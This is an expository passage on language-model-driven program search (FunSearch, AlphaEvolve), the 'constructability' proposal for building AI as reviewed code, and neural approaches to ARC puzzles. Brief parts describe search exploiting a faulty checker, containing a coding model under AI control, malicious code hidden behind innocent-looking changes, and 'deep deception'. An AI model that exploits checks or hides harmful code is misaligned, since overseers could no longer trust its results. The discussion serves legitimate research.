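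In an experiment described in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), the researchers replaced the language model with random changes to the code. On a related problem, these runs plateaued well short of the language model's results, even after 50 million programs. The researchers also had to do a lot of manual work before random changes could produce good programs. This supports Chollet's view that a network can supply something like intuition. But random changes did better than expected, which suggests that much of FunSearch's success came from the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the language model a modest role as a source of varied, grammatical programs with occasional interesting ideas, and they doubt that it made much use of information about the problem.

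### What people learned from reading the programs

FunSearch's most instructive program came from a search for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. These recipes help bound the growth rate of cap sets, which is the number C such that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly C^n points when n is large. Mathematicians had proved that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 12-digit strings, which raised the lower limit to 2.2184.

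The researchers then read the function to see how it chose the strings. They also ran FunSearch again to make the function more readable, this time subtracting a small penalty from the score for each string that the function ranked highly but the skeleton had to reject. A function with few such strings describes the set without relying on the skeleton to correct it. The penalty was too small to outweigh losing even one string from the set. The resulting function was longer than the original but showed its pattern more clearly.

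In the new version, the researchers noticed that the code always treated the twelve positions as four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). Rotating the digits within any group left a string's priority unchanged. The skeleton might still have accepted one string and rejected its rotated copy, so they checked whether the whole set had the same symmetry, and it did. Fewer than 1% of the possible sets of this size are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one.

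They then changed the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets, which made the search space small enough for FunSearch to handle longer strings. It found a full set of 15-digit strings, which it had failed to find without the symmetry. It then found a partial set of 24-digit strings that raised the lower limit on C from 2.2184 to 2.2202, more than four times the gain made before anyone had read the code.

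This is the best evidence that people can learn something from code found by search. People who read the function identified a new symmetry, checked it separately and used it to get a better result. A list of 792 strings contains the same symmetry, but it would have been much harder to notice there. However, the function was short, and its readers were experts who had built the system.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues learned a second, smaller lesson from the program that built the 512-point cap set. They noticed that the first 128 points it chose had no zeros among their coordinates. There are 256 such points, and they worked out which half was chosen from the way the code compared coordinates in mirrored positions. Of the 256, the set includes exactly those where at least two of three mirrored pairs match. They used this idea to describe the whole set as four groups of 128 points, a construction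 very similar to one already known in six dimensions.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines in any programming language. The language model usually proposes edits as diffs, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, to avoid rewriting a long file each time. The prompt can include background papers, earlier results and advice from the user.

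AlphaEvolve can optimize several scores at once, such as speed and memory use. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score, possibly because programs that do well in different ways give the language model more varied ideas. A second language model can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, including simplicity. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first, and runs tests that need more computation only on the programs that do well. FunSearch's checks had to take under 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many machines.

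AlphaEvolve also often evolves a program that searches for a solution, whereas FunSearch evolved one that constructs it directly. One call to the language model can then produce a program that searches through millions of candidates. This is how AlphaEvolve found its most famous result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it for this case in 56 years. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical search program and changed it in 15 steps. Among other things, it added random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The checker rounded the numbers to such values before testing them, so the final method is exact. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

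Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

### A readable rule for Google's data centres

The clearest practical case for readable output comes from Google's data centres. A scheduler assigns each computing job to a machine, and a poor choice can leave a machine with free memory but no free processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved a function to rank the machines that have room for a job:

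score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when c and m are equal, so they favour machines where the job would take the same share of each resource. A job that would take half of each scores −3. One that would take 80% of the processing power and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, although the shares add up to the same total. Anyone who knows school algebra can work this out, and can also spot a flaw in the code, which calls c and m "residuals" although they measure what the job would use, not what is left.

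Google uses the function across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by trial and error because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. But the function makes only one narrow decision inside a much larger system, after the scheduler has ruled out machines that cannot run the job.

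### Reading larger searches

AlphaEvolve's search programs are harder to learn from. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The final result was often a chain of specialised search programs, each improving on the best solution so far, and they say such programs are not easy to interpret. They could still study the mathematical objects the programs found, one of which inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the study.

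When they wanted a general pattern, they used a different mode, in which AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for every size of a problem and the checker scored it on many sizes. They found that showing it good solutions only for small sizes led to more general and more interpretable programs. One such experiment concerned Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite space is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand and arrived at a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one known, which led to another paper by Tao.

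For a related problem, AlphaEvolve wrote a general construction, a second AI system proved that it worked and derived a formula for its size, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check. Reading the construction was thus partly automated, although in higher dimensions the proofs were too difficult for the third system and people checked them by hand.

### Later systems

The approach spread quickly. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a survey of more than 180 papers on using language models to discover algorithms. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets had the language model write only three functions, which create a starting solution, improve it and disturb it, while fixed code ran the search. They found new best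 packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. After a person scaled up one evolved program, it also raised a bound in mathematical analysis from 0.96102 to 0.96258. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.8962 in 2025.

Some newer systems also change the language model during the search. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes ThetaEvolve, which trains the model on the results of its own proposals. FunSearch keeps the weights fixed, so everything the search has learned is in stored programs that people can read. Training the model moves some of that learning into the weights, although ThetaEvolve's final output is still code.

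Evolved code may also help build an opaque system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a year of applications, several of which improve neural networks. In one, AlphaEvolve helped a network find workable solutions to over 88% of electricity-grid problems, up from 14%. People can read AlphaEvolve's changes to the code, but the network still produces the answers.

### What the search costs and what it needs

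FunSearch needed about a million samples from its language model to get its results. The search for the full set of 15-digit strings took about two million, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating it would take two days of computing and cost $800 to $1,400. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-point cap set. AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models and typically needs only thousands of samples. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record on one of their easier problems for a few dollars, using many runs of a cheap model. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles at a total cost of $28, using a single Python script that calls the language model once per round.

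As samples become easier to generate, the checker becomes the main constraint. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a fast checker that gives graded scores, since a plain pass or fail does not show which of two failures is closer to success. Georgiev and colleagues found the same with a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touched gave AlphaEvolve little guidance, and a score based on the distances between them worked better. In this form, the method cannot handle tasks that lack a fast automatic check.

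How much a high score proves also depends on the checker. For the 512-point cap set, a computer can check all 130,816 pairs of points and confirm that the third point on each line is missing from the set, so nobody needs to trust the program that produced it. A packing heuristic's score covers only the test sequences, so reading the code can reveal weaknesses that the score does not, like the failure on 4, 7, 2, 6.

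A faulty checker is worse, because the search tends to exploit the fault. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, if a checker is meant to confirm that a function is never negative but tests it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve may find a function that drops below zero between them. They conclude that the checker's design strongly affects the results.

Writing a good checker takes human skill, and so does advising the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the subject. In one experiment, telling AlphaEvolve only that a construction of a certain size existed led it to constructions it had missed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes other users who spent many months discovering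 the hidden constraints and scores that would steer it towards valid solutions.

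## The case for building AI as reviewed plain code

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is one readable function inside a large system that people had already built. In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024), working at the French AI safety organisation Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, propose that language models write whole AI systems as ordinary code, with people and other models reviewing each change. They doubt that researchers will manage to explain neural networks after training them, and want systems that are understandable from the start. They call the idea speculative, and consider their argument that it is feasible stronger than their argument that it is safe.

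### How constructability would work

When a system built this way makes a mistake or needs a new feature, a language model opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the system's code. The pull request shows exactly which lines would change, and the change enters the shared code only if reviewers accept it.

Segerie and Gédéon sketch the process for a program that plays Go. KataGo, a strong Go engine built on a neural network, picks out the moves that lost a game and predicts better ones. A language model explains why a better move works, and another turns the explanation into code. Language models and people then review the new code, and automatic tests check the module it belongs to. The project keeps a record of every change, so anyone can later find out when and why a rule entered the code.

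The main benefit would be that the system is easier to correct. If a program that scores job applications has learned to mark down women, a reviewer could find the rule and delete it without retraining anything. Segerie and Gédéon also want a separate part of the code to set out the system's goals and how it judges its situation, which should make a harmful goal easier to spot. Where plain code is too hard to write, they would accept small neural networks, each trained on one narrow task with data that gives it little chance to learn anything else.

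They think a fully autonomous general AI would be too dangerous even if people could read its code, so they prefer to build many narrow programs that can work together, an approach known as Comprehensive AI Services. A household robot, for example, would have one function for washing the dishes and another for walking the dog. Unlike Voyager, a Minecraft agent that writes new functions as it plays, the robot would not learn after its release, and reviewers would have removed any dangerous skills beforehand.

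This approach gives up part of what people usually mean by general reasoning. When no existing program covers a task, someone has to ask the coding model for a new one, so the general ability stays in the coding model, which is an opaque network.

### What the plan requires

The coding model is also the most dangerous part of the plan. Segerie and Gédéon want it to match a very good programmer but not the best one, and to turn descriptions of problems into pull requests much as a translator turns English into French. Only deep learning can currently produce such a model, and nobody can guarantee that it is safe. Segerie and Gédéon would therefore keep it inside a laboratory, let out only code that had passed an audit, and use AI control, a set of precautions meant to work even if the model is trying to cause harm.

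The code might be huge, so the auditors would need very thorough tests and help from AI. Segerie and Gédéon cite SQLite as the example to follow, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. Robots would practise in simulations before release. Neural networks would generate these simulations, because a complete simulation of the world is too hard to write as code.

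Finally, every powerful AI would have to stay in a laboratory, which would require an international agreement. Segerie and Gédéon call this arrangement very unstable and do not think the world is heading towards it, but they consider coordination necessary under any plan. They also assume they can ignore "deep deception", which usually means deception that arises from parts that look harmless individually. This is a large assumption because the plan relies on reviewing one change at a time.

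### The example of Stockfish

Segerie and Gédéon's main evidence that plain code can be highly capable is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that was already superhuman before it adopted deep learning in 2020. Volunteers propose changes, and an automatic system tests each one over thousands of games. Between versions 1.0 and 10, Stockfish's Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the Elo formula, that 780-point lead gives the newer version an expected score of about 99% against the older one. So a program can improve greatly without growing, at least in a game where the result shows which version is better.

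A later change to Stockfish weakens the example. A chess engine searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation to judge the resulting positions. Stockfish's original evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had coded by hand. In August 2020, the project added a neural network that judges positions from basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network was about 93 Elo points stronger over 60,000 fast games.

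The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for five releases, thinking that it might suggest improvements to the network or the search. It did not, and in July 2023 they removed it, along with about a quarter of the engine's code. They explained, in a text reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, that it was probably the best of its class but no longer important. By then Stockfish used it only for positions that one side had nearly won, so removing it lowered the engine's rating by only about 2 Elo points. The difference in strength between the two evaluations was much larger, about 250 points according to Stockfish's wiki, which is quoted in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a post on the chess site Lichess. That difference gives the network an expected score of 81% against the hand-written evaluation. The notes for Stockfish 18 describe a new training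 process that can use more than 100 billion positions.

The 250-point gap is between a network that was still improving and code that nobody had worked on since 2020, so it does not show how good a hand-written evaluation could become. Stockfish's search is still ordinary code, but the developers replaced the hand-written evaluation, which contained most of the readable chess knowledge, with a network.

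### Whether code can hold enough knowledge

Segerie and Gédéon also point to Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training. In earlier research, people spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than one learned from about 900 human judgements. Eureka's reward functions are short and outperform those written by human experts. However, a reward function only scores the behaviour, and a trained network still has to produce it. Segerie and Gédéon would have the language model write all of the agent's code, which is much harder.

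They then estimate how much code a broadly capable system would need. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, those concepts would take 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. They estimate that Google's code took 600,000 years of work (30,000 engineers for 20 years), and cite a forecast that by 2030 a single AI developer could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of work.

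The estimate shows that the total need not be absurdly large, but its weakest assumption is that each concept takes ten lines. Nobody knows how to define "dog" in ten lines of code so that a program can recognise one in a photograph, and more programmers would not help much without that knowledge. The estimate also leaves out how concepts affect one another. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, and if only one pair in a million needed its own line, that would add 50 million lines.

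Segerie and Gédéon call this problem the crux of their proposal. People have not mastered Go or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without deep learning. This may be because people program slowly, in which case capable models would succeed. Or general, human-like performance may require densely connected networks, whose knowledge does not divide into separate parts. Segerie and Gédéon call this question "non-connectionism scalability". A good test would be whether plain code or a hybrid could beat AlphaZero, a network that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, or GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

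Segerie and Gédéon's best reason for optimism is that researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so at least some of its knowledge can be separated into pieces. But a grandmaster can learn a concept without being able to write it as code, and Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that the coding remains to be done. They also argue that, because code can use computing power too, their plan is compatible with the Bitter Lesson, the argument that methods that exploit more computing power work best in the long run.

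### The flower recognizer

To try out part of the idea, Segerie and Gédéon built a recognizer for one ImageNet class, which consists mostly of daisies. They divided the flower into parts and trained a very small network for each. The outline below gives the number of weights in each network and how often it was right about its own part:

```
whole flower        25 weights, 76%
    flower head     25 weights, 85%
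        petal      960 weights, about 90%
        disk       960 weights, about 90%
    leaf           960 weights, about 90%
    stem           960 weights, about 90%
```

An existing AI tool cut each photograph into segments. Language models were too unreliable at sorting the segments into petals, leaves and so on, so the researchers sorted them by hand. They trained the part detectors on single segments against a black background, then trained the upper networks to combine the results.

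The finished modular recognizer used six networks with nearly 3,900 weights in total. It was right 76% of the time on a test in which half the images showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. An ordinary network with about 1,000 weights was right 92% of the time, making a third as many errors.

However, it was easier to inspect and repair. On one image, the researchers could see that the petal detector was working and the disk detector was not. They also replaced the petal detector with one trained on slightly different data, without a noticeable drop in accuracy, whereas an ordinary network has no part labelled "petal" to replace.

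But the labels were not always reliable. In a discussion on *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, the Manifund page where the two sought money to continue, Gédéon reports that one detector had at first learned the wrong task and that the network above it had adapted to the error. Good overall accuracy therefore does not show that each part does its labelled task. The prototype also contains no plain code for recognising anything. It tests whether a network can be divided into parts, but not whether a language model could rewrite those parts as code.

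### Objections and replies

One reader commented that leading AI companies already plan to use a contained model to help with safety work. The reply was that constructability shares this step but produces a set of expert programs whose interactions people can see. Another reader warned that programmers can hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. A third said that anyone who has an AI tool write a text-matching pattern to replace a trained classifier is already doing constructability, which is true of small tasks and shows that the first steps can be modest.

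The most substantial objection came from a would-be funder on Manifund, who thought the project would most likely fail. The funder argued that plain code is impractical for the kinds of AI people worry about most, and that a hand-coded petal detector is of little use if nobody can break up the large, dangerous models. The funder also thought that replacing one big model with several smaller ones would already make it harder for a system to hide its reasoning. Gédéon agreed that the first splits would probably reduce performance the most, but worried that a group of opaque models could fail badly without precise review. He suggested that at least the code connecting them be written as plain code. The two positions ended up fairly close, and both were well short of an AI made only of code.

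The project would have extended the recognizer to five random ImageNet classes and tried to build a small language model from understandable parts. It did not go ahead, and Manifund lists it as unfunded, with $0 raised. In February 2026, a seminar series posted a recording of a talk by Segerie and Gédéon, also called *Constructability*.

### Related proposals

Conjecture, an AI startup, had published a similar plan, *Cognitive Emulation*, in February 2023. It aims for systems whose abilities people can predict and limit, as an easier step than building a general AI that shares human goals. Such a system would reason as people do. The explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of an AI that is good at chess for the same reasons people are. The plan is hard to assess because Conjecture withheld most technical details, fearing they would help companies racing to build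 powerful AI. One critic objected that the work would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful, since other researchers could not use parts of it. Conjecture's later roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, describes "cognitive software" as instructions one could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern. Unlike constructability, this approach does not require turning everything into traditional code.

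Other researchers want proof as well as readability. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that neural networks learn and then export what they have learned into code that a computer formally verifies, so that people never deploy the networks themselves. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge, much as people can write down some of what they know and cats cannot. If this is right, the crux becomes easier as AI improves. Segerie and Gédéon ask only for readable code, which they expect to be far easier to produce than proofs. They also note that a proof about behaviour in the real world is only as reliable as its model of the world.

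### What coding agents have built since

Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, have improved greatly since 2024, and several groups have used them to build narrow systems of plain code. Lango and Dušek (2025) describe the process closest to constructability in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*. Their programs turn database facts, such as Chopin's birthplace and year of birth, into sentences. One language model designs the program, a second writes its functions and a third writes tests. An evaluator runs the program and uses a language model to check whether each sentence matches the facts. Another model diagnoses failures and decides whether to rewrite a few functions or start again with a new design.

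The finished programs average 168 lines and use no neural network. Language specialists found no invented facts in 100 sentences from one version, whereas 5% of a language model's sentences on the same task contained serious inventions. To test whether people could follow the code, Lango and Dušek highlighted one word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers which line had produced it. The engineers were right every time and took 9.6 seconds on average. They also corrected every omission they were given, almost always within five minutes. This is good evidence of transparency, but the programs were short and only two people were tested. Some of the programs also failed on new date formats.

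Plain code has competed well with neural networks at control and games. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write controllers for simulated fluids, a task for which researchers usually train neural networks by trial and error. The agents could not use neural networks or look at hidden data in the simulator. With the same number of simulations, their controllers matched or beat the best trained network on 10 of 13 tasks. In *AutoHarness* (2026), programs averaged 0.870 on 16 one-player text games, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, a model OpenAI has since surpassed. The programs did better in three games and worse in five, so the two were about equal. Two-player games were much harder, because a player has to reason about the opponent during the game.

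All these projects used scores or automatic tests to choose which changes to keep. They show that agents can write capable plain code, but not that people could review every change to a large system.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent wrote game-playing programs and improved them by studying their failures. Its program for the video game Breakout got stuck at 387 points because it kept returning the ball along the same path. Codex found the loop in a recording and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when the score stops rising. After further changes, the program reached the maximum score of 864. Another program made a simulated four-legged robot walk about as well as trained neural networks do, but it planned its steps with a copy of the physics simulator, which such networks usually don't have.

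Results were worse on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long-term planning. The program scored 400 points by playing back a sequence of 86 moves with almost no reaction to the screen. Weng, who cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python, thinks code is also limited in complex perception. For robots, Weng would leave perception to small neural networks and use readable code for rules, safety limits and error recovery. Segerie and Gédéon would accept a similar hybrid.

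## The case that trained networks will do the reasoning

In the opposing view, neural networks will handle general reasoning as well as perception, relying on their learned weights and using code as a tool when it helps. A network might write a script for exact arithmetic or a long search, as a person uses a calculator, and do everything else without code.

### The Bitter Lesson and the reply

The usual starting point for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually outperform others, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method with less built-in knowledge and more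 computation overtakes it.

In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should stop building in concepts such as space, objects and symmetries. A DSL for ARC puzzles consists largely of such concepts.

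The reply is that Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with computing power. The 1997 chess program relied on search and hardly learned. Looking for programs is also a kind of search, so the lesson counts against hand-written knowledge but not against code that a machine finds. Stockfish's history fits this reading, since its developers dropped the hand-written evaluation and kept the search.

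This reply is sound, but blind program search gains little from extra computing power. If each step of a program has 10 plausible choices, ten times the computing power extends the search to programs only one step longer. If computing power doubled every two years, gaining that one step would take nearly seven years. A language model that proposes good candidates greatly improves the search, but much of the gain then comes from learning, so both camps can cite AlphaEvolve as evidence.

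### Why gradients help

Program search also suffers because it is hard to measure how close a program is to being correct. In the invented puzzle where a coloured cell spreads along its row, the correct program uses "max" to find the colour. With "min" in its place, the program returns black grids and fails all three demonstrations, just as a random program would. Giving partial credit for each correct output cell does not help, because the "min" program gets 18 of the 27 cells right, while a program that returns its input unchanged gets 21. A search guided by this score would move away from the "min" program, even though it is one word from correct.

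A neural network can improve more smoothly. It gives each possible colour of each cell a probability, and a small change in a weight changes those probabilities slightly. If the right colour's probability rises from 10% to 11%, the error falls, even though the finished grid would still be wrong. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which direction to move every weight to reduce the error, then moves them all slightly. A program search has to run each candidate program to find out how good it is.

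The contrast has exceptions. FunSearch works well where a graded score exists, and a language model can often identify what to fix in a failed program. Gradient descent can also get stuck.

Rules for perceptual tasks, such as recognising a dog in a photograph, are hard to state. Even ARC's tidy grids require some perception, because the solver has to decide which cells form an object. One network, VARC, treats each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports that VARC has 18 million weights and solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

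### Test-time training

VARC relies on test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples of one puzzle just before the network answers it. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used it with a language model of 8 billion weights that they had already trained on ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, their system works as follows:

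1. It sets aside one demonstration as a practice test and keeps the others as examples. Three demonstrations give three practice puzzles.
2. It makes up to 250 practice puzzles by reordering the examples, rotating or flipping the grids, and swapping colours. A quarter turn changes "spread along the row" into "spread along the column", but each practice puzzle still has one consistent rule.
3. It trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the practice puzzles and leaves the original network unchanged.
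4. It answers many transformed versions of the real test, reverses each transformation, and submits the two answers that win a vote.

This raised the model's score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 from 18.3% to 47.1%. In a smaller experiment, the model solved fewer than half as many puzzles without the transformed practice puzzles. Cole and Osman reported similar gains on ARC's private puzzles in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). Voting over transformed versions multiplied their network's accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training multiplied it by a further 3.

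The best evidence that trained networks will do the reasoning comes from comparing one with a model that writes programs. Li and colleagues' transductive network solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that their program-writing model solved. After Akyürek and colleagues applied their version of test-time training to the same network, it solved 73.5% of those puzzles. A network could therefore solve many of the puzzles that had seemed to need an explicit program.

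Programs still helped: combining this network with the program-writing model raised the overall score from 53.0% to 61.9%. Test-time training also raised the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly language-based reasoning tasks, from 50.5% to 57.8%. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on logical formulas that must be evaluated step by step. A few lines of code can evaluate such formulas perfectly, which fits the idea of code as a tool for particular jobs.

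After test-time training, whatever the system has learned about the puzzle's rule is in the adapter's numbers. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recover such a rule from VARC. For each puzzle, VARC learns a list of 512 numbers, called a task embedding, that is meant to represent the rule. The researchers made puzzles from 15 simple rules, such as moving a cell left or enlarging it, and trained a simple classifier to identify the rule from the embedding.

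After ordinary test-time training, the classifier was right 11.3% of the time, against 6.7% for guessing. Almost everything VARC had learned about the rule was in weights outside the embedding. When the researchers allowed only the embedding to change, the classifier was right every time, but VARC solved only 17% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Training the other weights afterwards raised the score again, but put part of the solution back into weights the classifier does not read. Even a perfect classifier can only choose among rules that people have already labelled, so it cannot write out a new one.

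### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is much smaller than Akyürek and colleagues' language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes it as a two-layer network with 7 million weights that improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. It works with the puzzle x, its current answer y and a scratch state z, which is a block of numbers that it carries from one step to the next:

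```
repeat up to 16 times:              (rounds of improvement)
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = network(x, y, z)    (update the scratch state)
        y = network(y, z)           (update the answer)
```

Each round applies the network 21 times, so 16 rounds apply it 336 times. Reusing the same weights gives TRM the depth of a very large network without the size. During training, the system compares y with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve its current answer. TRM also makes 1,000 transformed versions of each ARC puzzle and takes the most common answers.

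TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 puzzles. A four-layer version did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small data sets, but has no theory of why recursion helps so much.

On ARC, TRM's repeated rounds matter less than its design would lead you to expect. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a released copy of TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. It scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the last. Voting mattered more, since a single attempt at each puzzle scored 29.25%.

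TRM also learns a label for each puzzle, and giving it the wrong label reduced its accuracy from 40% to zero. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label may retrieve something like a program, which the rest of the network then runs, but they have not tested this. TRM can learn these labels because it trains on the test puzzles' demonstrations along with other puzzles. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained it from scratch on one test puzzle at a time, it solved at most 19.6% of them. Training it first on the separate ARC training puzzles, with no internet text, raised this to 37.5%.

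A person can watch TRM's answer change because y can be converted into a grid after each round, but the scratch state z has no such conversion. Researchers have looked most closely for a way to interpret hidden states in TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and two interacting networks. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) write in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that reasoning in hidden states removes a model's "most accessible audit trail".

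Given HRM's hidden state, simple classifiers could detect features such as a repeated digit in a Sudoku row with about 90% accuracy. But erasing the patterns the classifiers relied on affected HRM's answers no more than erasing random ones, so HRM did not seem to depend on the information in that form. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge hidden states by their measured effect on a model's predictions.

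HRM is also hard to predict. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that it could solve extremely hard Sudokus yet fail one with a single empty cell. On hard puzzles, its error typically stayed level for many rounds and then dropped suddenly to zero, which they describe as guessing. It sometimes settled permanently on a wrong answer. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed the failures on simple puzzles, so studying the network helped to repair it. But someone had to find the fault by testing the network on such puzzles, whereas they could rule it out in an ordinary Sudoku program beforehand by reading the code. Later designs address the wrong answers more directly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes one, Equilibrium Reasoners, that trains a network to settle only on solutions.

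### CompressARC

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) start CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, from random weights for each puzzle and train it on that puzzle alone. They apply the MDL principle by looking for the shortest program that prints all the known grids; it may print anything in place of the missing one. A short program should have captured the puzzle's rule, so whatever it prints for the missing grid is probably the answer.

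Trying every program would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix the program's overall form. It draws some random numbers z, passes them through a neural network, and prints the colours that come out. They then minimize this total:

L = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + cross-entropy(predicted colours, known grids)

Here p is a standard random distribution and q is the one learned for this puzzle. The first term, the KL divergence, is roughly the number of bits needed to specify z, and the second is the number needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids. They correspond to L(H) and L(D|H) in the MDL formula. Both change smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce them, whereas a search over ordinary programs has to jump from one program to another. Training on each puzzle takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes.

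One puzzle shows the advantage, because each of CompressARC's partly right answers led towards the correct one. Lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 steps, CompressARC's answer contained the dividing lines. After 200, it had blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350 most boxes had the right colour. By step 1,500 the answer was correct, apart from occasional errors that averaging removed.

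CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, which is impressive for a system that has seen no other puzzles. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. CompressARC is weaker evidence for the Bitter Lesson, because Liao and Gu designed its network by hand to treat rotations, reflections and colour swaps alike, and symmetry is one of the things Sutton says not to build in.

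CompressARC is also less closely linked to MDL than it looks, because it finds a compact z for a given network rather than the shortest program. Its total leaves out the weights. Liao and Gu justify this by saying that other parts take up most of the program's length, but even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits. Eight grids of the maximum size take only about 24,000 bits when written out cell by cell.

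An earlier system used minimum description length (MDL) to compress puzzle grids into symbolic models that people can read. In an example from *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), the model of one puzzle's grids grew from a length of 18 to 127, while the data left unexplained shrank from 12,359 to 1,711.

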